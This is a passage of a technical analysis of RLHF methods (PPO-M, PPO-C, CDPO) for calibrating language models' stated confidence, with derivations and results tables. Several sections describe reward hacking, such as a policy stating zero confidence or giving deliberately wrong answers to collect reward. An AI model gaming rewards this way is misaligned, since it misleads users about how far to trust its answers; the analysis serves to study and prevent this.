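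Leng and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison, and say that their dataset is for fine-tuning existing reward models, not for training new ones. They also tried adding the ordinary preference loss, but during training the model separated chosen from rejected responses about as well without it. They report that the addition didn't improve the calibration of the trained policy either, but that comparison is unreliable because its results for the calibrated loss alone exactly match those listed elsewhere in the paper for a variant of PPO-C.

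To check for forgetting, a developer can measure the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs after fine-tuning, which takes one pass through a benchmark. Adding the preference loss makes more sense if that accuracy falls.

### How large the confidence gap should become

Leng and colleagues present the loss as a way to encourage the right direction of preference. The size of the preference also matters, and it can be inferred from the formula with a short calculation, though they do not report this result.

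Take a group of responses that the reward model cannot tell apart, of which a share $q$ are chosen and the rest rejected. Let $g$ be the reward for high confidence minus the reward for low confidence on these responses. (For simplicity, treat all high scores alike and all low scores alike.) The average loss on the group is

$$-\,q\log\sigma(g)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-g)$$

The derivative with respect to $g$ is $\sigma(g)-q$. It is zero when $\sigma(g)=q$, which gives

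$$g^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The best gap is therefore the log-odds that a response of this kind is chosen. It is 0.41 when $q$ is 0.6, about 2.2 when $q$ is 0.9, and −2.2 when $q$ is 0.1.

If the reward model couldn't distinguish chosen from rejected responses at all, $q$ would be 0.5 everywhere, because each preference pair supplies one of each, and the formula would give a best gap of zero. The loss thus leads to the conditional target where the model can judge quality, and falls back sensibly to the neutral target where it can't. This assumes that the reward model's uncertainty during PPO resembles its uncertainty on the training pairs, which are easier than usual because of the filter on preference strength.

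### What a small beta does to a modest gap

A gap of 0.41 for a 60% chance looks like a mild and reasonable preference, but a weak KL penalty greatly magnifies it. Like the unearned bonus of 0.1 in the earlier example, it multiplies the optimal policy's odds of high against low confidence by

$$e^{g^*/\beta}=\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table gives the odds of high against low confidence in the optimal policy, assuming the starting policy is equally likely to write a particular high score and a particular low score. The values 0.05 and 0.01 are again the starting values for Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B.

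| Share chosen, $q$ | Best gap, $g^*$ | Odds at $\beta = 1$ | Odds at $\beta = 0.05$ | Odds at $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 3,300 | 1 to $4\times10^{17}$ |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 1.04 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 3,300 to 1 | $4\times10^{17}$ to 1 |

At $\beta=1$ and $q=0.6$, the policy states high confidence 60% of the time, which matches $q$. At $\beta=0.01$ it does so practically always, and even a response with a 51% chance of being chosen gets high confidence 55 times out of 56. The retrained reward model contains graded information about quality, but a policy that fully optimised against it would reduce that information to a choice between high and low confidence.

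Raising $\beta$ to 1 would also stop the policy from learning much else from the reward, and its confidence scores still wouldn't be calibrated. A policy that writes 9 on 60% of equally doubtful answers and 2 on the other 40% gives readers no way to tell which ones to check. It should write 6 on all of them. A developer could instead shrink only the confidence part of the reward, but would then rely on the starting model to choose sensibly among the intermediate scores.

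A short PPO run may end far from this optimum. Leng and colleagues sampled responses in batches of 512, so one pass over 20,480 prompts took 40 rounds of sampling. At most a quarter of the prompts asked for a confidence score, so the policy had at most about 5,000 responses from which to learn about confidence. In their plots, the PPO-M policy's confidence is only slightly lower than after ordinary PPO, with fewer 10s and more scores below 10. Longer training could bring the policy closer to the optimum given by the formula, so results from a short run may not hold if a developer trains for ten times as long.

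*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three reinforcement-learning methods meant to improve stated confidence. Under all three, confidence clustered heavily at a few high values when training started from the base model, and less so when it started from a model already fine-tuned to state better-calibrated confidence. These results support the calculation only loosely, because none of the three methods is PPO-M and the benefit of a better starting model suggests that habits from earlier training cause part of the clustering.

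### The reward model before and after

Leng and colleagues ran the four-mode test on the Llama reward model before and after retraining.

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs: prefers the chosen response | 2,460 of 2,974 (83%) | 2,442 of 2,977 (82%) |
| Chosen marked low, rejected marked high: prefers the chosen response | 1,440 of 2,982 (48%) | 2,060 of 2,983 (69%) |
| Two copies of the chosen response: prefers the high score | 2,908 of 2,984 (97%) | 1,915 of 2,984 (64%) |
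| Two copies of the rejected response: prefers the high score | 2,785 of 2,962 (94%) | 1,127 of 2,982 (38%) |

Retraining largely preserved the original ranking, with a loss of 18 pairs out of nearly 3,000. This is the best evidence that omitting the comparison between chosen and rejected responses did no harm here.

In comparisons between identical copies, retraining reduced the average preference for high confidence across chosen and rejected responses from 96% to 51%, so the general bias has almost disappeared. The difference in this preference between chosen and rejected responses grew from 3 points to 26, so the reward for confidence now depends moderately on quality. Confidence scores also overturn fewer judgements. When the better response was marked low and the worse one high, the model lost 1,020 correct choices before retraining and 382 after it.

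The retrained model still often misses the conditional target. It scores low confidence above high confidence on 36% of chosen responses, and high above low on 38% of rejected ones. By contrast, it picks the wrong response from a pair only 18% of the time. This is probably partly because judging one response is harder than ranking two. To judge whether "Confidence: 9" suits an answer, the model needs some absolute standard of quality, but ordinary preference training only teaches it to compare answers to the same prompt.

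Leng and colleagues plot the same change for the Mistral reward model but give no counts. The model's preference for high stated confidence on chosen responses weakened, and it began to score rejected responses higher when their stated confidence was low.

These tests use the same prompt, wording and score ranges as the training data, so they show that the retraining worked under those conditions but not that it generalises. Before retraining, the Llama model preferred the high score on 92% of chosen responses even without the confidence-query prompt. A developer should repeat the test without the prompt, with scores from 4 to 6, and with percentages or labels in place of whole numbers. Otherwise, a policy optimised against the reward model could find a format in which the old bias still raises its reward.

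### CDPO: the same idea for DPO

Because a DPO model is an implicit reward model, the same pairs can train it directly. Leng and colleagues call this version calibrated DPO, or CDPO. Its loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[&\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\\&+w\Big(\log\sigma\big(r(\hat x,y_c,h)-r(\hat x,y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(r(\hat x,y_r,l)-r(\hat x,y_r,h)\big)\Big)\Big]\end{aligned}$$

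where $r$ is the implicit reward. The line with $w$ is the calibrated reward-modelling loss again, and $w$ sets its weight. Leng and colleagues used 0.5 for Mistral-7B and 1.0 for Llama3-8B. In both cases they started from a model that had already gone through DPO and made one pass over the same preference data with $\beta=0.01$.

The top line is the ordinary DPO loss, without the confidence-query prompt or any scores. Leng and colleagues keep it to prevent forgetting, because a DPO model distinguishes good responses from bad ones through subtle differences in probability that further training could easily disturb. The risk is also greater than in PPO-M, where the retrained model only scores answers. A DPO model is also the policy, so damaging it directly makes its answers worse.

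The algebra supports the decision. When the two copies are identical, the probability of the response cancels, as in the four-mode test of Tulu, so the calibration terms do not directly constrain which answers the model gives. They can still change those answers indirectly, because the same weights produce both the answers and the scores.

With such a small $\beta$, the loss also takes a very long time to level off. Suppose a certain kind of response has a 60% chance of being chosen, and training has already multiplied the odds of high confidence on it by about 150. The implicit reward gap is then only 0.05, against an optimum of 0.41, and the push towards higher confidence has weakened by just an eighth. In practice, the learning rate and the number of steps determine how much confidence changes. A developer using CDPO should therefore measure calibration at several points during training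 and stop when it is best.

CDPO lowered the starting model's ECE in 23 of 24 comparisons across the two models, six datasets and two prompting styles. Its effect on general ability was mixed. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical problems, the Mistral model's score rose from 13.4 to 15.9 and the Llama model's fell from 15.9 to 14.7. Ordinary DPO on the same data also lowered the Llama score, to 15.2, so the choice of data accounts for some of the loss. Leng and colleagues suggest that better-tuned settings or a dataset designed for DPO might prevent the drop.

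### Pairs with hedges in place of numbers

The calibrated loss trains only on confidence scores, which people rarely ask for. There is little reason to expect the correction to carry over to confidence expressed in words. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, handled confidence labels much better than hedges.

The natural extension is to build confidence-contrast pairs from hedges. For a question with a known answer, the developer writes a plain and a hedged version of the same response. The reward model learns to prefer the plain version if the response is right and the hedged version if it is wrong. The loss keeps its form, with the plain version replacing the high confidence score and the hedged version replacing the low one. Because correctness replaces the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, $q$ becomes the chance that an answer of this kind is right, and the best reward gap depends on accuracy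 rather than on how often such answers are chosen.

Changing only the stated confidence is much harder with words than with numbers. Replacing a confidence score of 9 with a 2 changes one character, but adding a hedge also changes the length and tone of the response. In a long response, it may be unclear which claim the hedge applies to.

A reward model can easily learn to favour hedges from data meant to teach something else. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a control dataset that taught a reward model to prefer politer responses. The polite responses also contained 37% more hedges and were 29% longer. After training, the correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging between two responses was 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the base model. So besides matching each pair, a developer should check that hedges are not more common in the preferred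 responses across the whole training set.

Several existing methods help keep the rest of a response fixed when its stated confidence changes. The rewriting prompt in *RewardExplainer* (2026) is a good template for the edit. It tells a language model to change only the phrases that carry the feature, fix no mistakes, add no facts, and return nothing if a small edit isn't enough. The rule against fixing mistakes is very important here because a rewriter asked to make a wrong answer sound doubtful may correct it instead.

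Even a careful rewriter leaves traces of its own style. To reduce this effect, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrite a response to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so the rewriter's habits are present in both and largely cancel out.

Automatic checks can catch some failures. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit chosen responses with simple rules, one of which replaces confident, flattering or formulaic phrases with neutral wording. They discard an edit if its token overlap with the original is below 55%, or below 75% for code and 85% for maths. Edits to maths and code must also keep every number. These checks would need adjustment for hedges. "The answer is not 540" overlaps heavily with "The answer is 540" and keeps the number, but reverses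 the claim. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a four-word answer nearly triples its length, so a check that measured overlap against the longer version would also reject a good pair. Comparing the final answers directly would be more reliable.

For a neutral target, the developer can label the plain and hedged versions a tie. The best gap is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, just as it is when $q$ is 0.5. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which teaches the reward model not to reward surface features when the content is irrelevant. The same method would work for confidence, since tone should not raise the reward for an answer to the wrong question.

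### Evidence from training on edited responses

How the developer pairs the edited responses matters as much as the editing. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models to avoid five features, including vagueness, which they define as making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. Vagueness is related to hedging but differs from it, since a vague answer can be worded with complete confidence. They had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to the rejected response and paired the result with the original chosen response. Disagreement with human preferences fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, and overall scores on RewardBench barely changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list-style formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models hadn't overvalued those features before the training, which overcorrected.

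The same design would work badly for confidence. If every added pair sets a good response against a bad one that sounds certain, favouring certainty can only make the reward model rank these pairs worse. It could learn to give confident wording lower scores everywhere, including in correct answers. PPO-M avoids this by also including pairs of copies of the chosen response, in which the high-confidence copy is preferred.

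Liu and colleagues use edited responses to decide how much weight each ordinary pair gets in the loss. During training, they measure how much the preference for the chosen response changes when they neutralise its style, and add a penalty to that change if the preference flips. Pairs with a larger total get less weight, down to a minimum of 10%. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models look past style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion version. The measurements have to be updated during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model's overall RM-Bench score was 66.4, compared with 69.0 for ordinary training.

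Liu and colleagues also tried training on the edited pairs as extra preference data. The smaller model's average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9 to 74.4 with a low weight on the extra pairs and to 73.8 with a higher one. This is a mild warning for PPO-M but not a direct test of it, because each pair compares an edited chosen response with a different rejected response rather than with another version of itself. The main results also combine confidence with length, formatting and other aspects of style, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from confident wording. The rules only make chosen responses more neutral, so they can't reveal a penalty on hedges in rejected ones. Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge this limit when they propose editing both sides in future.

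A developer who trains on hedged pairs should hold out some hedging phrases for testing, since the reward model might only memorise that "I'm not entirely sure" is acceptable after a wrong answer. The ordering test by Fein and colleagues would then show whether the retrained model scores a hedged right answer above an unhedged wrong one.

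## Adjusting reward scores for confidence during PPO

A developer who doesn't want to retrain the reward model can correct its scores during PPO instead. This takes a few lines of arithmetic and no new preference data. But the correction has to depend on whether confidence is deserved, which is hard to determine from little more than the score of a single answer.

### A flat penalty on confidence

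The simplest correction subtracts a fixed multiple of stated confidence from every score. If $c$ is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the adjusted reward is

$$r(x,y,c) - \lambda c$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, lowering confidence from 0.9 to 0.1 saves 0.4 on a wrong answer to the sprint problem, and it saves the same 0.4 on the right one. The penalty discourages justified confidence exactly as much as bluffing.

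A flat penalty could still achieve the neutral target if $\lambda$ matched the reward model's bonus for confidence. But that bonus varies between responses, and with a weak KL penalty even a small mismatch can change the policy a lot.

It is easier to delete the confidence score from the response before the reward model scores it. Stated confidence then can't affect the reward, so the developer doesn't need to estimate how much it raises the reward. PPO-C does this, then adds a term meant to reward confidence only on good answers.

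### How PPO-C calculates the reward

Leng and colleagues add the confidence-query prompt to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts. All other prompts keep their ordinary reward. For a response to a prompt that asks for confidence, the calculation goes like this:

1. Extract the stated confidence, divide it by 10 to get $c$, and delete it from the response.
2. Score the bare answer with the unchanged reward model to get $\hat r$.
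3. Update a running average of these scores, $\bar r$, by adding 0.1 times the mean of the current batch to 0.9 times the old average. The weight of 0.1 is called $\alpha$.
4. Calculate the adjusted reward:

$$r_{\text{adj}} = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(c - 0.5)$$

The coefficient $w$ controls the strength of the adjustment, and the main experiments set it to 2. Answers that score above the running average are treated as good, so confidence above 0.5 raises their reward and confidence below 0.5 lowers it. For answers that score below the average, which are treated as bad, the effect reverses.

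Suppose the old average is 0.78 and the current batch has a mean of 0.98, which brings the average to 0.8. One answer has a bare score of 1.2 and another has 0.4.

| Bare score | Stated confidence | Adjustment | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | $2 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = +0.32$ | 1.52 |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | $2 \times 0.4 \times (-0.4) = -0.32$ | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | $2 \times (-0.4) \times 0.4 = -0.32$ | 0.08 |
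| 0.4 | 0.1 | $2 \times (-0.4) \times (-0.4) = +0.32$ | 0.72 |

If the higher-scoring answer is right and the other is wrong, the resulting order matches the conditional target: confident and right, doubtful and right, doubtful and wrong, confident and wrong.

### Confidence as a multiplier

Leng and colleagues don't analyse the incentives that this formula creates, but they are easy to derive by rearranging it:

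$$r_{\text{adj}} = \bar r + (\hat r - \bar r)\,\big(1 + w(c - 0.5)\big)$$

Stated confidence multiplies the distance between an answer's score and the running average. The range of the multiplier depends on $w$.

| $w$ | Multiplier at $c=0$ | Multiplier at $c=0.5$ | Multiplier at $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

At $w=2$, a response with zero confidence receives the running average as its reward, regardless of the answer's quality. In the example, bare scores of 1.2, 0.4 and −3 would all become 0.8. A policy whose answer would likely score below average can therefore get a higher reward by writing "Confidence: 0", and it then has no incentive to improve the answer from −3 to 0.4. The incentive returns only if the policy can score above the average or states some confidence. The ordinary reward on all the other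 prompts limits the damage, because it still trains the same policy to answer well.

When $w$ is above 2, worse answers earn more than better ones at low confidence. With $w=3$ and zero confidence, the better answer in the example earns 0.6 and the worse one earns 1.0. The main experiments use $w=2$, the largest value that never rewards a worse answer over a better one at the same confidence.

The formula is also linear in confidence, so it pushes the policy toward a confidence score of 0 or 1, like the linear reward discussed earlier. When the policy writes its confidence score, it can't be sure how the reward model will score the answer. Let $m$ be the expected reward score minus the running average. The expected adjustment is $w\,m\,(c-0.5)$, which is largest at $c=1$ if $m$ is positive and at $c=0$ if $m$ is negative.

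The size of the possible gains and losses matters as well as their probability. An answer with a 90% chance of scoring 0.05 above the average and a 10% chance of scoring 0.6 below it has an $m$ of −0.015, so the best confidence to state is 0.

As with PPO-M, a weak KL penalty weakens this only slightly. A short run can still reduce ECE by replacing some of an overconfident model's 10s with lower confidence scores, and PPO-C had lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all of Leng and colleagues' main comparisons.

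### What a quadratic score does differently

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards make honest confidence the best strategy. Let $f(c)$ be the reward for a right answer and $g(c)$ the reward for a wrong one. Part of their condition is that

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0$$

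at every level of confidence. In other words, when confidence rises slightly, the gain on a right answer and the loss on a wrong one must be in the ratio $1-c$ to $c$. At a confidence of 0.9, the loss has to be nine times the gain. Under PPO-C, the ratio depends on how far right and wrong answers score from the running average, and it is the same at every level of confidence. It can therefore satisfy the condition at one level at most.

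The Brier score is a quadratic penalty with the right ratio at every confidence level, so the best confidence to state is the true probability $p$ of a right answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, then subtract the Brier score. With honest confidence, the expected reward is $p^2$, so a better chance of being right always increases it. PPO-C at $w=2$ lacks this property because every below-average answer can get the same reward by stating zero confidence.

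Even a quadratic penalty fails if its weight is too large. If the weight is 2 and an answer has a 25% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns at most −0.125 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and show that the weight on the quadratic penalty (the Brier score) must not exceed 1 when a right answer is worth one point. This limit serves the same purpose as the limit of 2 on $w$.

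*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by generating the answer first, treating it as fixed, and training the policy only on the confidence score that follows. Its reward is logarithmic instead of quadratic, but it also makes the true probability that the answer is correct the best confidence to state. A developer could train answers and confidence separately in PPO-C too, so that the confidence term no longer affects how the policy learns to answer.

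The quadratic and logarithmic rewards can be computed only if each answer can be marked right or wrong. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and checked the answers by exact string match. ECE on HotpotQA was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). Most RLHF prompts, however, have no answer key. A developer could, with some effort, test the Excel function requested in one of Leng and colleagues' training prompts, but a condolence letter has no right answer to compare it with.

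Without an answer key, a developer could still remove the pull towards extremes, for example by converting the bare score into a number $q$ between 0 and 1 and subtracting a multiple of $(c-q)^2$ from the reward. The best confidence would then be the expected value of $q$, which can be anywhere on the scale. This confidence would be calibrated only if $q$ matched the real probability of a right answer, and PPO-C's running average is a poor basis for estimating that probability.

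### One average for every prompt

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt. PPO-C compares the scores for all prompts with the same average, so these constants affect which answers it treats as good.

Suppose answers to history questions typically score 3, answers to coding questions typically score 1, and the running average is 2. A poor history answer that scores 2.5 is still above the average, so at $w=2$ its adjusted reward is 2.9 with a confidence of 0.9 and 2.1 with a confidence of 0.1. An excellent coding answer that scores 1.5 is below the average, so its adjusted reward is 1.1 with a confidence of 0.9 and 1.9 with a confidence of 0.1. The policy would learn to express high confidence on history questions and low confidence on coding questions, regardless of how good its answers are.

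Comparing each answer's score with the average for several sampled answers to the same prompt cancels the constants, but it also removes any information about how hard the question is. The policy would learn to express low confidence in below-average answers to an easy question even if all the sampled answers are right, and high confidence in the best answers to a hard question even if all of them are wrong. A single average across prompts can do better if answers to hard questions score lower. The loss doesn't guarantee this, so a developer should check it on questions with known answers. If the AUC of the bare scores, pooled across prompts, is close to 0.5, they give PPO-C almost no useful signal.

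The average score is also the wrong threshold for correctness. If scores are spread evenly around the average, half the answers fall below it no matter how accurate the policy is. When 90% of the answers are right, at least 40% of all answers are right but score below average, and PPO-C rewards the policy for expressing low confidence in them. When only 10% are right, at least 40% of all answers are wrong but score above average, and PPO-C rewards the policy for expressing high confidence in them.

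The threshold also moves during training. The average rises as the policy improves, so the same answer can go from above average to below it. If the batch mean rises steadily, an average with $\alpha=0.1$ trails it by nine batches' worth of improvement. A typical answer then counts as slightly better than average and earns a small bonus for confidence, which is the bias that PPO-C is supposed to remove.

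### Missing scores and confidence in words

If the policy leaves out its confidence score, PPO-C sets $c$ to 0.5 and the adjustment is zero, just as if the policy had written "Confidence: 5". A policy that could tell its good answers from its bad ones would earn more by stating a score, but any other policy would lose nothing by leaving it out. Bani-Harouni and colleagues are much stricter. They give −3 to a response in the wrong format, while valid responses to their single-answer questions earn between −1 and 1.

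The neutral default is reasonable when the policy states no confidence, but it is riskier when the policy states its confidence in a form that the parser misses. "Confidence: extremely high" contains no number, so a parser that matches only digits would leave the phrase in the response. The reward model would then score the response with its original bias, and the policy could learn to use this wording instead of a number. A score on the wrong scale can do more harm. If the policy writes "Confidence: 90" and the code divides it by 10, $c$ is 9 and the multiplier is 18 instead of at most 2. A developer should therefore cap $c$ at 1, delete confidence statements even when parsing fails, and track how often it fails.

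Leng and colleagues handle missing confidence scores differently when they evaluate the trained policy without letting it write out its reasoning. They let the policy try up to ten times, then add "Confidence: " to the response and have the policy complete it. If that fails too, they use the most common score among the other responses. This gives nearly every answer a score, but the calibration results therefore don't measure how often the policy would leave the score out.

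PPO-C doesn't correct for hedges in the answer itself. If a response says "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 540" and ends with "Confidence: 9", PPO-C removes only the ending before scoring. The hedge still affects the score, and the multiplier changes the size of its penalty. Suppose the plain answer scores 1.2, the hedge lowers this to 0.7, and the running average is 0.8. At a confidence of 0.9, the hedge lowers the adjusted reward from 1.52 to 0.62, so the penalty grows from 0.5 to 0.9. At a confidence of 0.1, it lowers the adjusted reward only from 0.88 to 0.78. PPO-C also scales any other bias in the reward model, such as a preference for long answers, nearly doubling it when the policy states high confidence and almost removing it when the policy states low confidence.

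Responses to prompts that don't ask for a confidence score get no correction. A developer could try to extend PPO-C by having a second model rate the confidence expressed in the text and rewrite the answer without that confidence. But the rewrite would have to leave the rest of the answer unchanged, and the same requirement makes hedged training pairs hard to build.

### Changing w and alpha

Leng and colleagues varied $w$ and $\alpha$ on Llama3-8B, with the model answering directly instead of showing its working. The table shows their results averaged over six datasets. MT-Bench tests general ability with 80 multi-turn questions, scored up to 10.

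| $w$ | $\alpha$ | Average ECE | Average AUC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 8.03 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 7.91 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 7.87 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 7.97 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 7.97 |

Raising $w$ from 0.5 to 2 lowered ECE on all six datasets, but average AUC didn't improve. The stronger adjustment made the policy less confident overall without making its confidence a better guide to which answers were right. A flat penalty might have done much the same for an overconfident model, but Leng and colleagues don't include this useful baseline. General ability fell slightly as $w$ rose, with Arena-Hard down from 14.7 to 13.7. Each setting has one reported figure and no measure of variation between runs, so the small differences may be noise.

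Setting $\alpha=0$ fixes the average at its initial value, the reward model's mean score on its own evaluation data. Accuracy and ECE then add up to between 0.987 and 1.000 on every dataset, which again suggests that the policy wrote "Confidence: 10" almost every time. This is probably because most of the policy's answers scored above the fixed average, so PPO-C rewarded confidence nearly everywhere. If so, using a badly placed average as the threshold can cancel the whole correction.

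With $\alpha=1$, the average is the mean of the current batch. ECE was higher than at $\alpha=0.1$ on all six datasets, though average AUC was about the same. It isn't clear why ECE was higher, since using the current mean removes the lag.

Leng and colleagues also tested a version that uses the average only as a threshold. It adds $w\,|\hat r|\,(c-0.5)$ to the score of an answer at or above the average and subtracts the same amount from the score of an answer below it. Average ECE was 0.39 at $w=0.5$ and 0.37 at $w=1$, about as good as the original formula. (In another version of the paper, Leng and colleagues give the threshold results at $w=0.5$ as the main results for PPO-C on Llama3-8B, so anyone comparing published figures should check which formula produced them.)

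The original formula is still safer. The threshold version depends on the absolute size of the score, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves arbitrary, so adding 5 to every score would greatly change the adjustments. The adjusted score also jumps at the average. With $w=1$, full confidence and an average of 0.8, a bare score of 0.79 becomes about 0.40, while 0.81 becomes about 1.22.

Combining PPO-C with the retrained reward model from PPO-M didn't help. In the same direct-answer tests, average ECE was 0.44, compared with 0.33 for PPO-C alone and 0.37 for PPO-M alone. Leng and colleagues suggest that the retrained model may be unsuited to scoring answers without confidence scores, because it was retrained only on responses that included them. PPO-C also deletes the confidence score before the reward model scores the answer, so the preference learned in PPO-M can't apply.

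## How well the two methods calibrated the trained models

Leng and colleagues used each method to train two models, then tested them on six sets of questions with known answers. Both methods lowered ECE in almost every test, but they did little to improve how well stated confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones. Marking every answer "Confidence: 8" would have given a lower average ECE than either method.

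### The experiments

The policies started as supervised fine-tuned (SFT) versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with no prior RLHF. Each run used the same 20,480 prompts. For PPO-M and PPO-C, the confidence-query prompt was added to 25% of the single-turn prompts. Leng and colleagues compare the results with the SFT model, ordinary PPO on prompts that never ask for confidence, and "PPO + query" in the table below, which uses the same prompts as PPO-M but keeps the uncorrected reward model.

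The six test sets include GSM8K (1,319 questions), SciQ (1,000) and CommonsenseQA (1,221). TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Object Counting has 1,000 about how many things a sentence lists, and Professional Knowledge combines four MMLU subjects such as law and medicine. Each model answered every set both directly and step by step. For direct answers it had 16 tokens, enough for the answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. For step-by-step answers it had 256 tokens and explained its reasoning first, and GPT-4o then marked the answer and extracted the score.

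The table gives averages over the six sets, calculated from the published results.

| Model and answer style | Measure | SFT | PPO | PPO + query | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct | ECE | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| | AUC | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| | Accuracy | 51% | 54% | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | ECE | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
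| | AUC | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| | Accuracy | 58% | 64% | 64% | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, direct | ECE | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| | AUC | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| | Accuracy | 55% | 56% | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | ECE | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| | AUC | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| | Accuracy | 62% | 63% | 64% | 63% | 64% |

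PPO-C had lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 combinations of model, answer style and test set, and PPO-M did in 23. The exception was Llama3-8B on Professional Knowledge with step-by-step answers, where PPO-M and ordinary PPO were nearly equal (0.433 and 0.431). Neither method meaningfully reduced average accuracy.

PPO-C lowered ECE more on Llama3-8B, and PPO-M lowered it more on Mistral-7B. The reason is unclear, but the same $w$ may have corrected one model more strongly than the other, because PPO-C's adjustment grows with the spread of the reward scores and the two models were trained with different reward models.

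In their introduction, Leng and colleagues say that PPO-M reduced Llama3-8B's ECE on GSM8K by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Both figures match their results table, but only for step-by-step answers and with PPO + query as the baseline. In that comparison, ECE fell from 0.2553 to 0.1909, and accuracy rose from 74.3% to 77.0%. The ECE reduction is 6.57 points against ordinary PPO, and 4.5 points with direct answers.

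Part of that gain comes from better answers, because a model that keeps giving a confidence score of 10 becomes less overconfident as it answers more questions correctly. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, the extra accuracy accounts for 2.73 of the 6.44 points and lower stated confidence accounts for the other 3.71.

### Changing only the reward model

PPO-M and PPO + query differ only in the reward model, so comparing them is the most direct test of whether a biased reward model makes a policy overconfident. PPO-M had lower ECE in all 24 comparisons.

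The results also give a rough idea of how confident each policy was. Average stated confidence can't be higher than accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum when no confidence bin is underconfident. For Llama3-8B with direct answers, the sum averages 0.94 for the SFT model, 0.997 for PPO + query, which used the uncorrected reward model, and 0.92 with the retrained reward model. The PPO + query policy seems to have learned to write "Confidence: 10" after nearly everything. For Mistral-7B, the three sums are 0.95, 0.97 and 0.88. The uncorrected reward model raised the sum less there, perhaps because those runs used a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate.

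Ordinary PPO had a much smaller effect. The sum of accuracy and ECE rose by only about one point from the SFT model in all four settings. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, with higher ECE and lower AUC, but ECE was higher in only 11 of the 24 comparisons and AUC was lower in 15. This makes sense because a reward model can favour "Confidence: 10" only if the policy writes confidence scores during training, and the prompts for ordinary PPO contained no requests for them. The bias is therefore most harmful to developers who add such requests to their training prompts without first checking the reward model.

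### What a constant confidence score would achieve

ECE can fall because confidence more closely tracks whether each answer is correct, or because the model becomes a little less confident about everything. A baseline that keeps the answers from ordinary PPO but replaces all their confidence scores with the same number helps separate these two causes. Its ECE is the difference between that number and accuracy, and its AUC is 0.5. Leng and colleagues don't include this baseline, but it is easy to calculate from their accuracy results.

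| Model and answer style | PPO-M | PPO-C | PPO answers all marked 9 | PPO answers all marked 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Llama3-8B, step by step | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Mistral-7B, step by step | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

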